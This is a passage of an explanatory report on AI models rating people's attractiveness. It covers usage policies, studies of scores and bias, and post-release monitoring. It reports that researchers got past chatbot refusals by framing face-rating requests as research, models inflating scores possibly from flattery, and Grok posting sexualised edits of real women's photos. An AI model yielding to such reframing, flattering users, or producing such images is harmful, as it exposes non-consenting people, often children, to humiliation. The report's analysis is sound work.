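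Researchers could close part of this gap without judging any child's face. They could repeat Lee's task, telling half the pupils that an AI had ranked the profiles and the other half that the other players had. In a more direct test, they could give adults random scores for their looks, show some of the scores to other participants, and explain afterwards that the scores meant nothing. They would need about 115 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on stress, sadness and anxiety in Lee's first experiment.

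## How AI models respond to rating requests, and what their scores measure

A developer can forbid its customers to ask for ratings of people, and it can train its model not to give them. The rules apply to the person asking, who has probably never read them and could lose an account for breaking them. Training has more influence on how the model responds when, for example, a pupil uploads a class photo and asks for ratings.

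### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "evaluation or classification of individuals" on the basis of social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data. Taken literally, this would stop users from asking whether a date is handsome, whether a manager is being unreasonable, or how their classmates rank. OpenAI probably means something narrower, since its examples are social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes, and several neighbouring rules closely match bans in the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* describes the banned social scores as those that lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A rating that one user reads and forgets does not lead to either kind of treatment.

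Another OpenAI rule fits the class photo better. It bans "shaming or otherwise stigmatizing the body type or appearance of minors", which covers faces as well as bodies. OpenAI lists it under teenagers' use of its products, but the wording protects any child, including one in someone else's photo. The rule applies only if a ranking shames the people in it. Ranking a child last in a group chat very likely shames them, but rating a child 8 out of 10 in a private conversation does not.

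OpenAI is more explicit about appearance when teenagers are the users. Its Teen Safety Blueprint, which calls for protections across the industry, names appearance ratings among its concerns. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) asks for extra care over body image with users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers other developers six policies, including one on "harmful body ideals and behaviors", for use with a free OpenAI model that checks content against written rules. Developers don't have to use these policies, which OpenAI calls a starting point. Protections based on the user's age also don't cover a 15-year-old when her 19-year-old brother uploads a photo of her class.

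Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids "shaming, ranking, or critiquing people's bodies based on their size or shape", whatever their age. Ranking classmates from thinnest to heaviest clearly breaks this rule. Anthropic has no equivalent rule about faces, but ranking faces to humiliate or bully someone breaks a more general rule. Anthropic also forbids users from scoring people on trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. Unusually, this rule depends on what the scored person knows.

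The two companies' rules lead to different results for four of the requests considered earlier:

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Rank classmates' faces | Forbidden if it shames or stigmatises them | Not named, but forbidden if it humiliates or bullies them |
| List classmates from thinnest to heaviest | Forbidden if it shames or stigmatises them | Forbidden |
| Score an ex-partner's trustworthiness | Forbidden on a literal reading | Forbidden without notice or consent |
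| Rank job applicants | A person must review high-stakes steps | A qualified person must review the ranking, and applicants must learn that AI was involved |

In its guidance on enforcing the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Google treats "using someone's image without their consent" as a privacy violation. Using a classmate's photo might fit that wording, but the rule is about generating content and also mentions intimate imagery, so it is unclear whether it covers a written rating. xAI, which makes the Grok models, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. They ban undressing real people in images or otherwise sexualising them, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Ranking the faces in an ordinary class photo would not break that ban.

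OpenAI leaves more to the user. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, it told models to avoid gratuitous negativity about individuals. If a user complains that a colleague types slowly, for example, the model should sympathise without mocking the colleague. Users could override this default by asking explicitly, provided no other rule prevented it. OpenAI also told models to assume that users have permission to share the material they submit for tasks such as translation and classification. A pupil may well have permission to share a class photo without the classmates having agreed to be ranked.

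### How often models refuse

*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Dolan's report on chatbots' face ratings, compared four widely used models with human raters. All five authors work for Qoves, the company whose face-analysis tool Agrawal and colleagues studied, and four of them own shares in it. Qoves sells personalised beauty advice, so it stands to benefit from a finding that general chatbots flatter people. However, the researchers registered their plan in advance and published their analysis code, which makes it easier for others to catch a slanted analysis.

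Grandas and colleagues used photos of 102 adults, with an average age of about 28, who had consented to the use of their pictures in research. All had neutral expressions, faced the camera and posed under the same lighting. In an earlier project, 2,513 people had rated the faces from 1 (much less attractive than average) to 7 (much more attractive than average). The researchers gave the same task to GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20, showing each face in a separate conversation.

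Some models refused in the pilot tests. One replied that "this type of evaluation can be harmful". The researchers then added a short instruction that framed the task as research, and the refusals almost disappeared. In the main study, the models refused only 10 of 6,324 requests.

All ten refusals came from Claude, which refused 1.6% of its 612 requests. The overall refusal rate was lower, at 0.16%, partly because two-thirds of the requests went to Grok, which never refused. Claude's refusals involved only three faces. The researchers submitted each face to Claude six times, so it must have rated those three the other eight times, even though the person and the request were the same.

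The models' refusals in this study depended heavily on how the researchers described the task. The description was true and the people in the photos had consented, so answering was reasonable. But the models could not check either fact, and a face-rating app could supply a similar description with every request. Grandas and colleagues note that two earlier research teams also reworded their requests to get past refusals. The study doesn't show how often these models refuse an ordinary user, because the researchers discarded the pilot data and reported no refusal rate. Refusals that depend on wording may still stop a pupil who asks once and gives up, but they will not stop a company that wants to build a rating product on a general model.

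### The same request, accepted and refused

Refusals can also vary from one attempt to the next. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested this with requests to alter faces rather than rate them. They asked image models from OpenAI and Google to make each of 1,002 AI-generated faces look Hispanic, Black, White or Asian, and gay or straight. They tried each of the eight requests per face up to five times.

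Google's model refused almost no requests. OpenAI's model never produced an image for about 24% of the requests, and it sometimes refused a request on one attempt and accepted it on another. It refused more often when the request included "gay" than "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or White ones.

Inconsistent refusals give very little protection against a persistent user. Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests to rank a class, and each attempt is independent. A pupil who sends the request five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one ranking (1 − 0.8⁵). The pupil needs only one, and can post it without mentioning the refusals.

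Datta and colleagues also asked the two models to judge sexual orientation from 150 of the faces. Both consistently refused to say whether a single person was gay or straight. When the researchers asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, one model refused 91% of the time and the other 92%, but they answered the rest. If the same happens with looks, a developer that tests only requests to rate one face could miss failures to refuse requests to compare several.

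The models also accepted some requests in one form that they refused in another. They declined to read sexual orientation from a face but would redraw the face to "look gay". The results were consistent enough that separate image classifiers could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that won't rank the people in a class photo might likewise agree to cast them in a film, with a heartthrob and an ugly sidekick, which people in the group chat would easily read as a judgment of looks.

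### What a 4 out of 7 means

When the models did answer in the study by Grandas and colleagues, they rated faces much higher than people did. The four models gave an average score of 4.71, compared with 3.02 from people. The models and people still ranked the faces in a fairly similar order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this similarity, with 1 meaning an identical order and 0 meaning no relation.

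| Rater | Average score | Rank correlation with average human opinion | Repeat reliability of a single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | about 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | about 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | about 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| One person | 3.02 | 0.59 | not measured |

Every model's average score was above 4, the middle of the scale, so a user who takes a 4 to mean "average" would misread it. A 4 from Grok is more than a point below what Grok usually gives a face. No model gave any face the lowest score, and only Grok gave the highest.

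Grandas and colleagues suggest three explanations for the high scores, all untested. Developers train models partly on human approval, and people may approve of flattering answers. Safety measures may discourage low scores more than high ones. Or the models may use a different standard for an average face, because they learned from huge numbers of internet pictures, many badly lit or taken from odd angles, and the study's photos look good by comparison. If the last explanation is right, the high scores don't come from leniency, and a blurry class photo might score much lower.

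Dedicated rating sites seem to have the same problem. Grandas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which five AI face-rating websites all gave higher scores than a group of surgeons in training, but ranked the faces in a similar order. The faces were all AI-generated images of white women, so the result may not apply to the people who use such sites.

### How many pairs a ranking gets wrong

Even a rank correlation of 0.75 leaves room for many mistakes in a class of 30. If the models' scores and people's average ratings both follow normal distributions, it corresponds to an ordinary correlation *r* of 2 sin(π × 0.75 / 6), or about 0.77. The model and the human average would then agree on which of two randomly chosen faces is better-looking with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*) / π, or about 78%. They would disagree on the other 22%, or about 97 of the 435 pairs in the class. The model would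 therefore order each pupil wrongly relative to six or seven classmates, on average.

These figures are approximate, because statistical tests showed that the real scores did not follow normal distributions. Most of the reversed pairs would also involve pupils whom people rate almost equally. But a list of 30 names doesn't show which pupils were nearly tied, so the pupil in thirtieth place may be there because of a difference people would barely notice.

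A typical rater's order had a correlation of 0.59 with the average of everyone else's, which implies about 127 reversed pairs. A classmate who ranks the class alone is probably a poorer guide to general opinion than three of the four models. A chatbot's order is closer to the average view than to any one person's taste, which partly answers the question of whose opinion it offers.

That comparison favours the models because Grandas and colleagues averaged each model's scores over several runs, while each person rated a face only once. Models give different answers to the same request at different times. Repeat reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between faces rather than noise between runs. It was 0.79 for Claude and GPT, so about a fifth of the variation was noise. For Grok it was 0.32, so about two-thirds was noise.

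Averaging repeated runs removes much of the noise. If one run has reliability *r*, the average of *k* runs has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). To reach 0.95, the researchers needed 6 runs each from Claude and GPT, 9 from Gemini and 41 from Grok, whereas an ordinary user asks only once.

These estimates of what that user would get assume that the noise is unrelated to how people see the faces. A single set of scores from Claude or GPT would reverse about 111 pairs, which is slightly better than a typical person. A single set from Grok would reverse about 168, not far from the 217 or 218 that random ordering would produce. If the user repeated the request, the two runs would disagree on about 91 pairs for Claude or GPT and about 172 for Grok, so a pupil near the bottom of Grok's first list could easily be in the middle of its second.

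An earlier experiment by the psychologist Robin Kramer, which Grandas and colleagues discuss, did find that people agreed with each other more than with ChatGPT. Kramer used one score per face, 63 raters and 40 faces, all white. The single scores may explain part of the difference. The more uniform set of faces may also contribute, since people may agree more easily about faces from one group.

A real class would probably be harder to rank than the faces in the study. Those faces varied in age, and people and models agreed partly because both preferred younger ones. Classmates are nearly the same age, so age would contribute little to agreement. The models also saw large, clear portraits of adults, whereas a class photo shows children's faces that are small and sometimes half hidden. Nobody knows how well models reproduce people's opinions of children's looks, and few would want researchers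 to collect the ratings needed to find out. Newer models may be better at ranking adults' faces, but that would not show how well they rank children in a class photo.

### Whose standards a score reflects

Grandas and colleagues also compared scores across groups of faces. People rated men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's, after allowing for age and ethnicity. In the models, this gap was only about 0.1 to 0.2 points. Relative to white faces, all four models rated Black faces 0.34 to 0.44 points higher than people did. Gemini, however, rated West Asian faces 0.70 points below white ones, similar to the 0.61-point gap in people's ratings.

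Two-thirds of the faces were white, and only about 13 were Black and 10 West Asian, so a few unusual portraits could have produced the ethnic differences. The researchers think the gaps probably reflect the particular faces in the set. Ayo Omolewa reported a bias against darker skin, but in different models that he attributes to TikTok.

Even with better data, it would be unclear what counts as an unbiased score for looks. Treating men and women more equally than people do is an error if a model is meant to predict people's ratings, but an improvement if it is meant to treat groups equally. A developer has to choose between copying people's prejudices and departing from their opinions, because there is no objective measure of attractiveness to use instead.

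The models' training makes the choice harder to see. The models learn from pictures paired with captions and other text from the internet, much of it in English and much of it about celebrities or stock photos. Their scores therefore partly reflect how people have described similar faces online. Standards of beauty vary by place, sometimes greatly. Grandas and colleagues mention the Aka, a Central African people who commonly file their teeth into points and find square teeth unattractive. A model trained mostly on Western pictures could give an Aka teenager a low score for pointed teeth that other Aka find attractive.

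It is not clear which people's taste the models follow most closely. Their scores matched women's ratings slightly better than men's, but the differences between groups of raters were small. The earlier project did not record the raters' ethnicity or culture, so nobody can check whether the models agree more with white raters than with others. Even a perfect estimate of average opinion would not show what a particular user would think. In two studies cited by Grandas and colleagues, shared taste accounted for about 60% of the variation in attractiveness ratings, and individual taste accounted for the rest.

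### When looks affect other scores

Someone's looks can also influence scores meant to measure something else. People credit good-looking strangers with unrelated virtues, such as intelligence, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models do the same.

Researchers used photos of 462 people and a second version of each photo with a beauty filter applied. Human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter, and none less attractive. The researchers showed the photos one at a time to seven small open models and asked 91 questions about jobs, character and circumstances. Each question offered two answers, such as whether the person was confident or insecure, and the researchers varied the order of the answers so that it would not determine the result.

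Attractiveness affected the models' answers in 86.2% of the scenarios, on average. In 94.8% of the scenarios that tested for a halo effect, the models were more likely to give the positive trait to the attractive version. Both photos showed the same person, so a real difference in intelligence or confidence could not explain the change.

These percentages count how many questions showed an effect, not how large it was. A filter that moved a model from calling 50% of faces confident to calling 55% confident could count as much as one that moved it to 90%. The models also had to pick one of two answers, while a chatbot can decline or say that a photo does not show confidence. The researchers left out commercial models such as GPT-4 because the photos' owners did not allow those models to be used on them, and they add that GPT-4's safeguards often blocked replies about a single face. The results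 show that the bias exists in some models, but do not measure how strongly it affects the chatbots that most people use.

These findings weaken the idea that a score for character is separate from a score for looks. If a model shares the bias that links beauty with intelligence, a pupil it ranks low for beauty will also tend to rank low for intelligence, and the second ranking will look like independent confirmation of the first. This adds a practical problem to the moral objection to physiognomy.

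The same bias matters when people have good reasons to want a score. An employer may ask a model to judge a CV that includes a photo, or a landlord may submit a tenant's application with a passport scan attached. Neither has asked about looks, and the answer won't show them how much the face contributed. Removing the picture before the model processes the document is a simple remedy. A developer could check whether this is needed by submitting the same CV twice, once with the original photo and once with the filtered one, and comparing the scores.

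### Whether accuracy helps

More accurate models would help answer these complaints when they score people's work or conduct. If a model wrongly ranks an applicant below a weaker candidate, the applicant may lose the job and the employer may lose the better worker. Both have reason to want fewer mistakes, and if the scores are mostly noise, the employer has no good reason to use them.

Accuracy also matters to the blind woman who wants to know whether her date is handsome. She learns very little from a model that gives nearly everyone a 4 or a 5. Since the models are better at ranking faces than at choosing a number, it would be more useful to tell her whether most people would probably find him better- or worse-looking than average. A developer could support this answer by comparing his score with the model's scores for a large set of other adults' faces, but would have to decide whose faces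 to include.

For the class photo, accuracy brings no similar benefit, because nobody has to make a decision that depends on the order. A mistaken ranking unfairly humiliates one pupil instead of another, but a correct one still humiliates the pupil most people would have put last, and takes away that pupil's best reply, that the machine got it wrong. The pupil may already suspect what the others think, but Lee and colleagues found no sign that expecting a low place makes it hurt less. Correcting all 97 reversed pairs would change who gets hurt, but someone would still be ranked last.

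A ranking with errors can still do harm, because readers react to how accurate they believe it is. A class that takes Grok's list seriously will tease whoever comes last, even if a second request would have put that pupil fifteenth. A model could warn that roughly a quarter of the pairs are probably in the wrong order, but the pupil who posts the list can crop the warning out of the screenshot.

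## Why these harms are often found only after release

Most of the harm from a ranking happens outside the conversation, after the model has replied. Before release, a developer can ask the model to rank thousands of faces and read every answer, but the testers will not see a pupil crop one of those answers and post it, or what the class does next.

### Harm that no tester or reviewer sees

Chatbot companies learn about bad answers largely from the people who receive them, who can press a thumbs-down button or cancel a subscription. If a pupil asks a chatbot to rank their classmates, the classmate ranked thirtieth has no conversation to report and may not have an account. The pupil who asked got what they wanted, so the developer may see only a satisfied customer even if the ranking upset ten others.

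A reviewer who reads the conversation may see nothing wrong either. Chatbots tend to rate faces generously, so the reply may well be a list of kind remarks about 30 smiling children. The reply reads the same whether the pupil deletes it or posts it. The mockery of losers on Omoggle likewise comes from viewers, not from the score. Repeated use is just as hard to see, because a reviewer who samples one conversation in 10,000 will not notice that pupils at one school have made 40 rankings in a term.

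Researchers such as Grandas and colleagues have good reason to test models on photos of consenting adults. Others use CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos. But a volunteer or a celebrity has much less to fear from a score than a 14-year-old. Tests on these photos can show whether scores are accurate or biased, but not what classmates do with the scores.

Other companies also build products on a developer's model. A face-rating app, for example, can send its customers' photos to a general model and turn the replies into score cards. The developer sees the requests, but not the cards, the customers' ages or the people they share the results with. If an app runs a model on the user's device, as the home-made version of Omoggle does, the developer sees nothing. Microsoft's *Understand considerations for face analysis* tells companies that use its face tools to prevent uses of their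 systems that are prejudicial to people because of their appearance. That leaves prevention to the company closest to the users, which may consist of only two people.

App stores could act as a second check, but a recent case involving sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) is discouraging. Qué!'s *Deepfakes sexuales TikTok* (2026) covers an outside report that found almost 50 apps in Apple's App Store for making these images, and Apple removed three of them. TikTok replied that it had not found the advertisements described in the report.

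Effects on body image also take months or years to appear. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, describes Anastasia Vlasova, who joined Instagram at 13 and developed an eating disorder that she blamed on the app. When the newspaper interviewed her at 18, she had begun seeing a therapist about a year earlier. AI developers replace their models far more often than that. By the time a ranked pupil sees a doctor, the model that produced the ranking may have been withdrawn, and the doctor would struggle to separate its effect from everything else that happened at school.

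### What a clean test can rule out

Even if testers could recognise every harmful reply, they would miss rare ones. If one reply in 100,000 does serious harm, the chance that a test of 10,000 replies contains no harmful one is (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰˙⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The developer would probably find no harmful replies and release the model, and its first 10 million replies would include about 100 that do serious harm.

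A test that finds no harm still puts an upper limit on the plausible rate of harm. If the true rate were *p*, a test of *n* replies would find no harm with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After finding no harm in 10,000 replies, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A rate just under this limit would still mean almost 3,000 serious cases in 10 million replies.

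| Replies tested | Chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies | Highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible | Cases at that rate in 10 million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | less than 0.01% | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |

Choosing the right requests to test helps more than testing more requests. Suppose all the serious harm came from class rankings, which made up one reply in 1,000, and one class ranking in 100 was harmful. A test of 300 class rankings would then have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful case. But the developer would first have to think of testing class rankings.

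These figures are also reliable only if the tested requests resemble real ones and a tester can recognise a harmful reply by reading it. With class rankings, the harmful reply may be identical to 99 harmless ones except that somebody posted it, so testers would have to follow what happened in the class to find it.

### Facebook's research on Instagram

Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, and by 2019 its researchers were using surveys, focus groups and diary studies to find out how the app affected teenagers. According to Wells and colleagues, one slide from that year read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The researchers later concluded that social comparison was worse on Instagram than on TikTok or Snapchat, because Instagram focuses heavily on bodies and lifestyle. A 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg cited their work.

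Facebook did not share its research on teenagers' mental health with outsiders. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt visited its headquarters in January 2020 to discuss the subject, and recalled that nobody suggested the company had research showing a problem. When two US senators asked for the research in August 2021, Facebook replied with a six-page letter that left it out and called its internal studies proprietary. The public learned of the studies a month later because Frances Haugen, a former employee, had passed internal documents to the press and Congress. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, counts 19 studies of teenagers' health among the papers she disclosed.

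The research was weaker than the headlines implied. Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the "one in three" referred only to girls who had already reported problems with body image. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram made them feel better about their body image and 45.5% said it made no difference. Girls who reported any of 11 other difficulties, such as loneliness or anxiety, were more likely to say Instagram helped than that it hurt.

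NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) pointed out that the figure for body image came from 150 respondents. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of one third has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. Before releasing the slides, Facebook added notes warning that its methods could not establish whether Instagram caused anything. The psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR that teenagers' own opinions are poor evidence of harm because they have heard so often that social media is bad for them.

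A survey result can look large or small depending on the denominator, as a dispute over Instagram and suicidal thoughts shows. The Wall Street Journal reported that 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. NPR found that these percentages came from 16 people, out of more than 2,500 surveyed. Facebook preferred to describe the result as a share of all respondents, which is about 0.6%. But even a rate below 1% can mean many people when a product has so many users. If the same rate held for the roughly 22 million American teenagers who were logging on to Instagram every day, that would be more than 130,000 people. The survey can't establish that it did, or that Instagram was to blame.

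Facebook also ran an experiment, which is a stronger method. Carrier Management (2025) describes court filings by US school districts about "Project Mercury", in which Facebook and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who gave up Facebook. After a week without it, they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts allege that the company then stopped the research instead of publishing it. Its spokesman Andy Stone, quoted by LegalReader, replied that this was a pilot that had tried and failed to overcome expectation effects. People who believe that quitting will help may feel better for that reason alone. This is a fair criticism of the pilot, but also a reason to run a better study, such as one that compares people who give up Facebook with people who give up a favourite game.

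Documents unsealed in the litigation add to the impression that the company did not want to know. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes an internal goal of getting academics to "disavow" Haidt, while the company was turning down employees' proposals to study its effects on teenagers' health. Meta, formerly Facebook, appealed after a Los Angeles jury found it to blame for young users' addiction to social media, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In August 2026, US states accused it in court of hiding research, according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). About a week later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states. That settlement, reported in PBS News' *Meta reaches $17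 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), does not establish whether the accusation was true.

Even after Facebook found a problem, it did not necessarily know how to fix it. Teenagers in its focus groups said that like counts made them anxious, so the company tried hiding the counts in a test called Project Daisy, but saw no change in users' overall wellbeing. Executives still argued that the feature would make the company look good to parents and the press, and Facebook released it as an option in May 2021. An average can hide a benefit to the few teenagers who take rejection hardest, but the company's own researchers admitted that they struggled to identify who was most at risk.

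### Why Grok's misuse came out faster

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face-analysis service that estimated people's emotions, gender and age, along with details such as hair and make-up. New customers were shut out immediately, and existing customers had another year. Microsoft said that experts do not agree on what emotions are, that the link between expressions and feelings varies between groups of people, and that customers could use such estimates to stereotype people or deny them services.

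These functions did not rate anyone's looks, but the case is relevant because none of Microsoft's reasons depended on watching customers for years. Critics could have made the same points on the day the service opened, and some psychologists had long made them about emotions, so Microsoft could have acted sooner. It kept the functions in its own app for blind people because it decided the benefit was clearer there.

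The misuse of Grok in early 2026 also harmed people who had not made the requests. Users of the social network X replied to photos of real people, mostly women, and asked Grok to edit the photos to show those people in bikinis or nearly naked. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often directly beneath the original photos, so the people in them could see what had happened and journalists could collect examples. Regulators in several countries demanded answers, and X restricted the feature within weeks.

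Those images, like Facemash, were discovered quickly because they were public. If Grok had sent each one privately to the user who asked for it, the people shown would have found out much later, though many users would still have shared the images. A private ranking of a class isn't posted under anyone's photo, so how quickly Grok's critics acted doesn't indicate how soon anyone would notice one.

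### Does TikTok score its users' looks?

Ayo Omolewa's November 2026 claim that TikTok contains models that rate attractiveness is harder to assess because the alleged scoring happens inside the app. He reports finding more than 25 models there in total. According to 24horas' *Batería, movimientos y hasta si te duermes* (2026), he says that others use the phone's battery level and screen brightness, and that one tries to tell whether the user has fallen asleep. TikTok has not publicly confirmed any of this. In a version of its terms of service dated February 2021, it acknowledges analysing content automatically to personalise search results, tailor advertising and detect spam and malware, but does not confirm the models Omolewa describes.

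The best independent check is still West and colleagues' study, *A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box*, which reported no attractiveness score. The team built a custom operating system to record what TikTok and Instagram did on a phone. TikTok wrote its estimates of age and gender to an encrypted file, and the team found no evidence that the estimates left the phone. *Impressively Scary* (2025), which reports interviews with 21 users about these models, shows TikTok's output as an age and a number labelled "boy_prob".

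This does not refute Omolewa, because the team began its work in 2022 and apps change. After publishing its results, the team looked at Instagram again and found a new model with more than 1,500 concepts, about three times as many as before. Omolewa also says he extracted the models, which the team did not do. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where the researchers worked, extracting them would have broken the apps' terms of service.

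If other engineers find the same files in the same version of TikTok, that will show that the app contains a model for rating looks, but not that TikTok uses it on its users. A beauty filter might need such a model, or the files could be left over from an abandoned feature. Someone would have to observe the model running, as West's team did with the age estimates. To show that the score affects who gets seen, researchers would then have to compare how widely TikTok spreads videos that differ only in the face.

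Plastic Surgery Practice's *Changing Your Face for Your Following* calls it "likely" that TikTok gives each face a numerical ranking and promotes the more attractive ones. Its evidence is The Intercept's report on instructions to human moderators, which TikTok said were aimed at "preventing bullying". It is plausible that TikTok has shipped a model that rates attractiveness, but there is no good evidence that the model decides whose videos people see.

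### Ways to find the harm sooner

Post-deployment monitoring means tracking how people use a released system and the effects of that use. Every monitoring method has a large gap when the system ranks people who are not its users.

The simplest step would be a form that anyone could use, without an account, to report that a chatbot had scored them. A pupil could attach a screenshot from the group chat. But the pupil would have to know about the ranking and which chatbot produced it, and a cropped list of names does not show its source or what the user asked for. To check the report, the company might need a photo of the child, which parents may not want to send. *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes tools that help creators find and report unauthorised AI versions of themselves. These tools do not fill the gap, because most pupils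 are not creators in this sense and a written ranking contains no likeness to detect.

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems so that developers can learn from one another's mistakes. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news coverage, and a 14-year-old who stops eating lunch with her classmates rarely makes the news. Such databases can show that a kind of harm exists, but not how common it is, because they don't record how often people used the system safely.

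Developers can count requests without having staff read private conversations. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. Such a tool could show that requests to rank classmates rise at the start of the school year. The minimum size protects users, but it may also hide rare requests. The tool also analyses only conversations with the AI, so it could count the rankings but not how many were later shared in a group chat.

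Independent researchers could ask questions that a company would rather avoid. Andrew Przybylski of Oxford University told Wells and colleagues that the technology industry has the data and that scientists need access to it. In 2021 Facebook linked surveys of tens of thousands of people to records of what they had seen on Instagram. Nobody could do the same for the pupils in a class photo, because a chatbot company has no usage records for people who never used its product. Researchers would have to find and question them separately, with their parents' permission.

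Outsiders can also test a product without the company's help. Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026) reports that CCDH, a group that campaigns against online abuse, set up TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old boys, and that one in four of the videos recommended to them broke TikTok's own safety rules. A similar test of chatbots could use computer-generated class photos, so that no real child would be ranked. This would show how readily a chatbot ranks children, but not what happens to a real class afterwards. The TikTok test had the same limit, because fake accounts could not show whether the videos harmed any boys.

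Schools are best placed to see this kind of harm. A teacher may notice that a pupil has a new nickname, and a counsellor may hear where it came from. However, pupils often keep this from adults, and a school may record the incident as ordinary bullying without mentioning AI. If one school in 500 had a serious case in a term, a panel of 200 schools would have no cases about two-thirds of the time. By the rule of three, a panel would need about 1,500 schools to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

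Combining methods would close some of these gaps. If a developer counted requests for class rankings while a large panel of schools recorded the rankings' effects, researchers could roughly estimate how often a ranking leads to serious harm. This would require schools to ask which tool produced a ranking and rival developers to share their counts.

### Late discovery or a failure to look

Developers could have foreseen some of these harms. Facemash showed in 2003 that students would rank each other's faces without permission, and the dispute over Peeple in 2015 showed how people react to the prospect of strangers scoring them. Computer scientists have also worked for years with CelebA, a dataset that marks each celebrity as "Attractive" or not. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of the dataset's 202,599 images, found that women's faces received the label more often overall,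 but that having both older and more masculine features counted much more heavily against women than against men. Anyone who trained a model on that label could have checked for this double standard before releasing the model.

Developers can anticipate this kind of harm, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it restricted descriptions of faces, but the restriction also denied those descriptions to blind users. Many predicted harms never happen, and people looking back at a disaster tend to remember only the warnings that came true.

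Developers could foresee the kind of harm but not how often it would occur. They could know before release that a ranking puts some child last and that pupils share screenshots. They need evidence from real use to learn whether serious harm follows one ranking in 100 or one in 100,000, and whether pupils who are refused go to a worse app. A company can reasonably say that it learned the rate only after release, but it has a much weaker excuse if it never tested how its system handled requests for rankings.

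Meta's experience may discourage companies from researching whether their products cause harm. Critics could quote Meta's researchers because the company had employed them and let them record their findings. A rival that never asked teenagers how they felt would have had no slides to leak and fewer documents to hand over in court. Voluntary research is therefore a weak safeguard, which is one argument for requiring companies to assess risks to children before releasing a product.

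## What age-appropriate design codes require

British regulators have expected companies to assess such risks since 2021, when the transition period for the UK Children's Code ended. This is an age-appropriate design code, a set of legal or official standards for online services that children are likely to use. Australia, Canada and several American states have since written their own, though American courts have blocked parts of one of the state codes. Most of these rules protect children as users, so they could make it hard for a face-rating app to score a 15-year-old customer but do much less for one whose photo is uploaded by a classmate.

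### The UK Children's Code

Parliament provided for the code in the Data Protection Act 2018 and left the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, to write it, as the ICO's *Background to the Children's Code* explains. The code covers most commercial online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including apps, games and news services. It applies even if children are not the intended audience, according to the ICO's *Introduction to the Age appropriate design code*.

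The code is not legislation, so departing from it does not automatically break the law. But the ICO and the courts must take it into account, and the ICO warns that companies that don't follow it will probably struggle to show that they complied with data protection law. Companies that break that law can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Six of the 15 standards in the ICO's *Age appropriate design* matter most for scoring:

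- **Best interests.** Companies must make the best interests of the child a primary consideration when they design a service.
- **Impact assessment.** Before launch, they must identify and reduce the risks that their use of personal data creates for children who are likely to use the service. The risks to consider include low self-esteem, social anxiety, bullying and peer pressure.
- **Age-appropriate application.** They must either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks or give every user the protections meant for children.
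- **Detrimental use of data.** They must not use children's data in ways that have been "shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing", or that go against government advice or other rules.
- **Profiling.** Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Companies must leave it off by default unless they have a compelling reason, and may allow it only if they protect the child from harmful effects.
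- **Nudge techniques.** They must not use design tricks that lead children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings.

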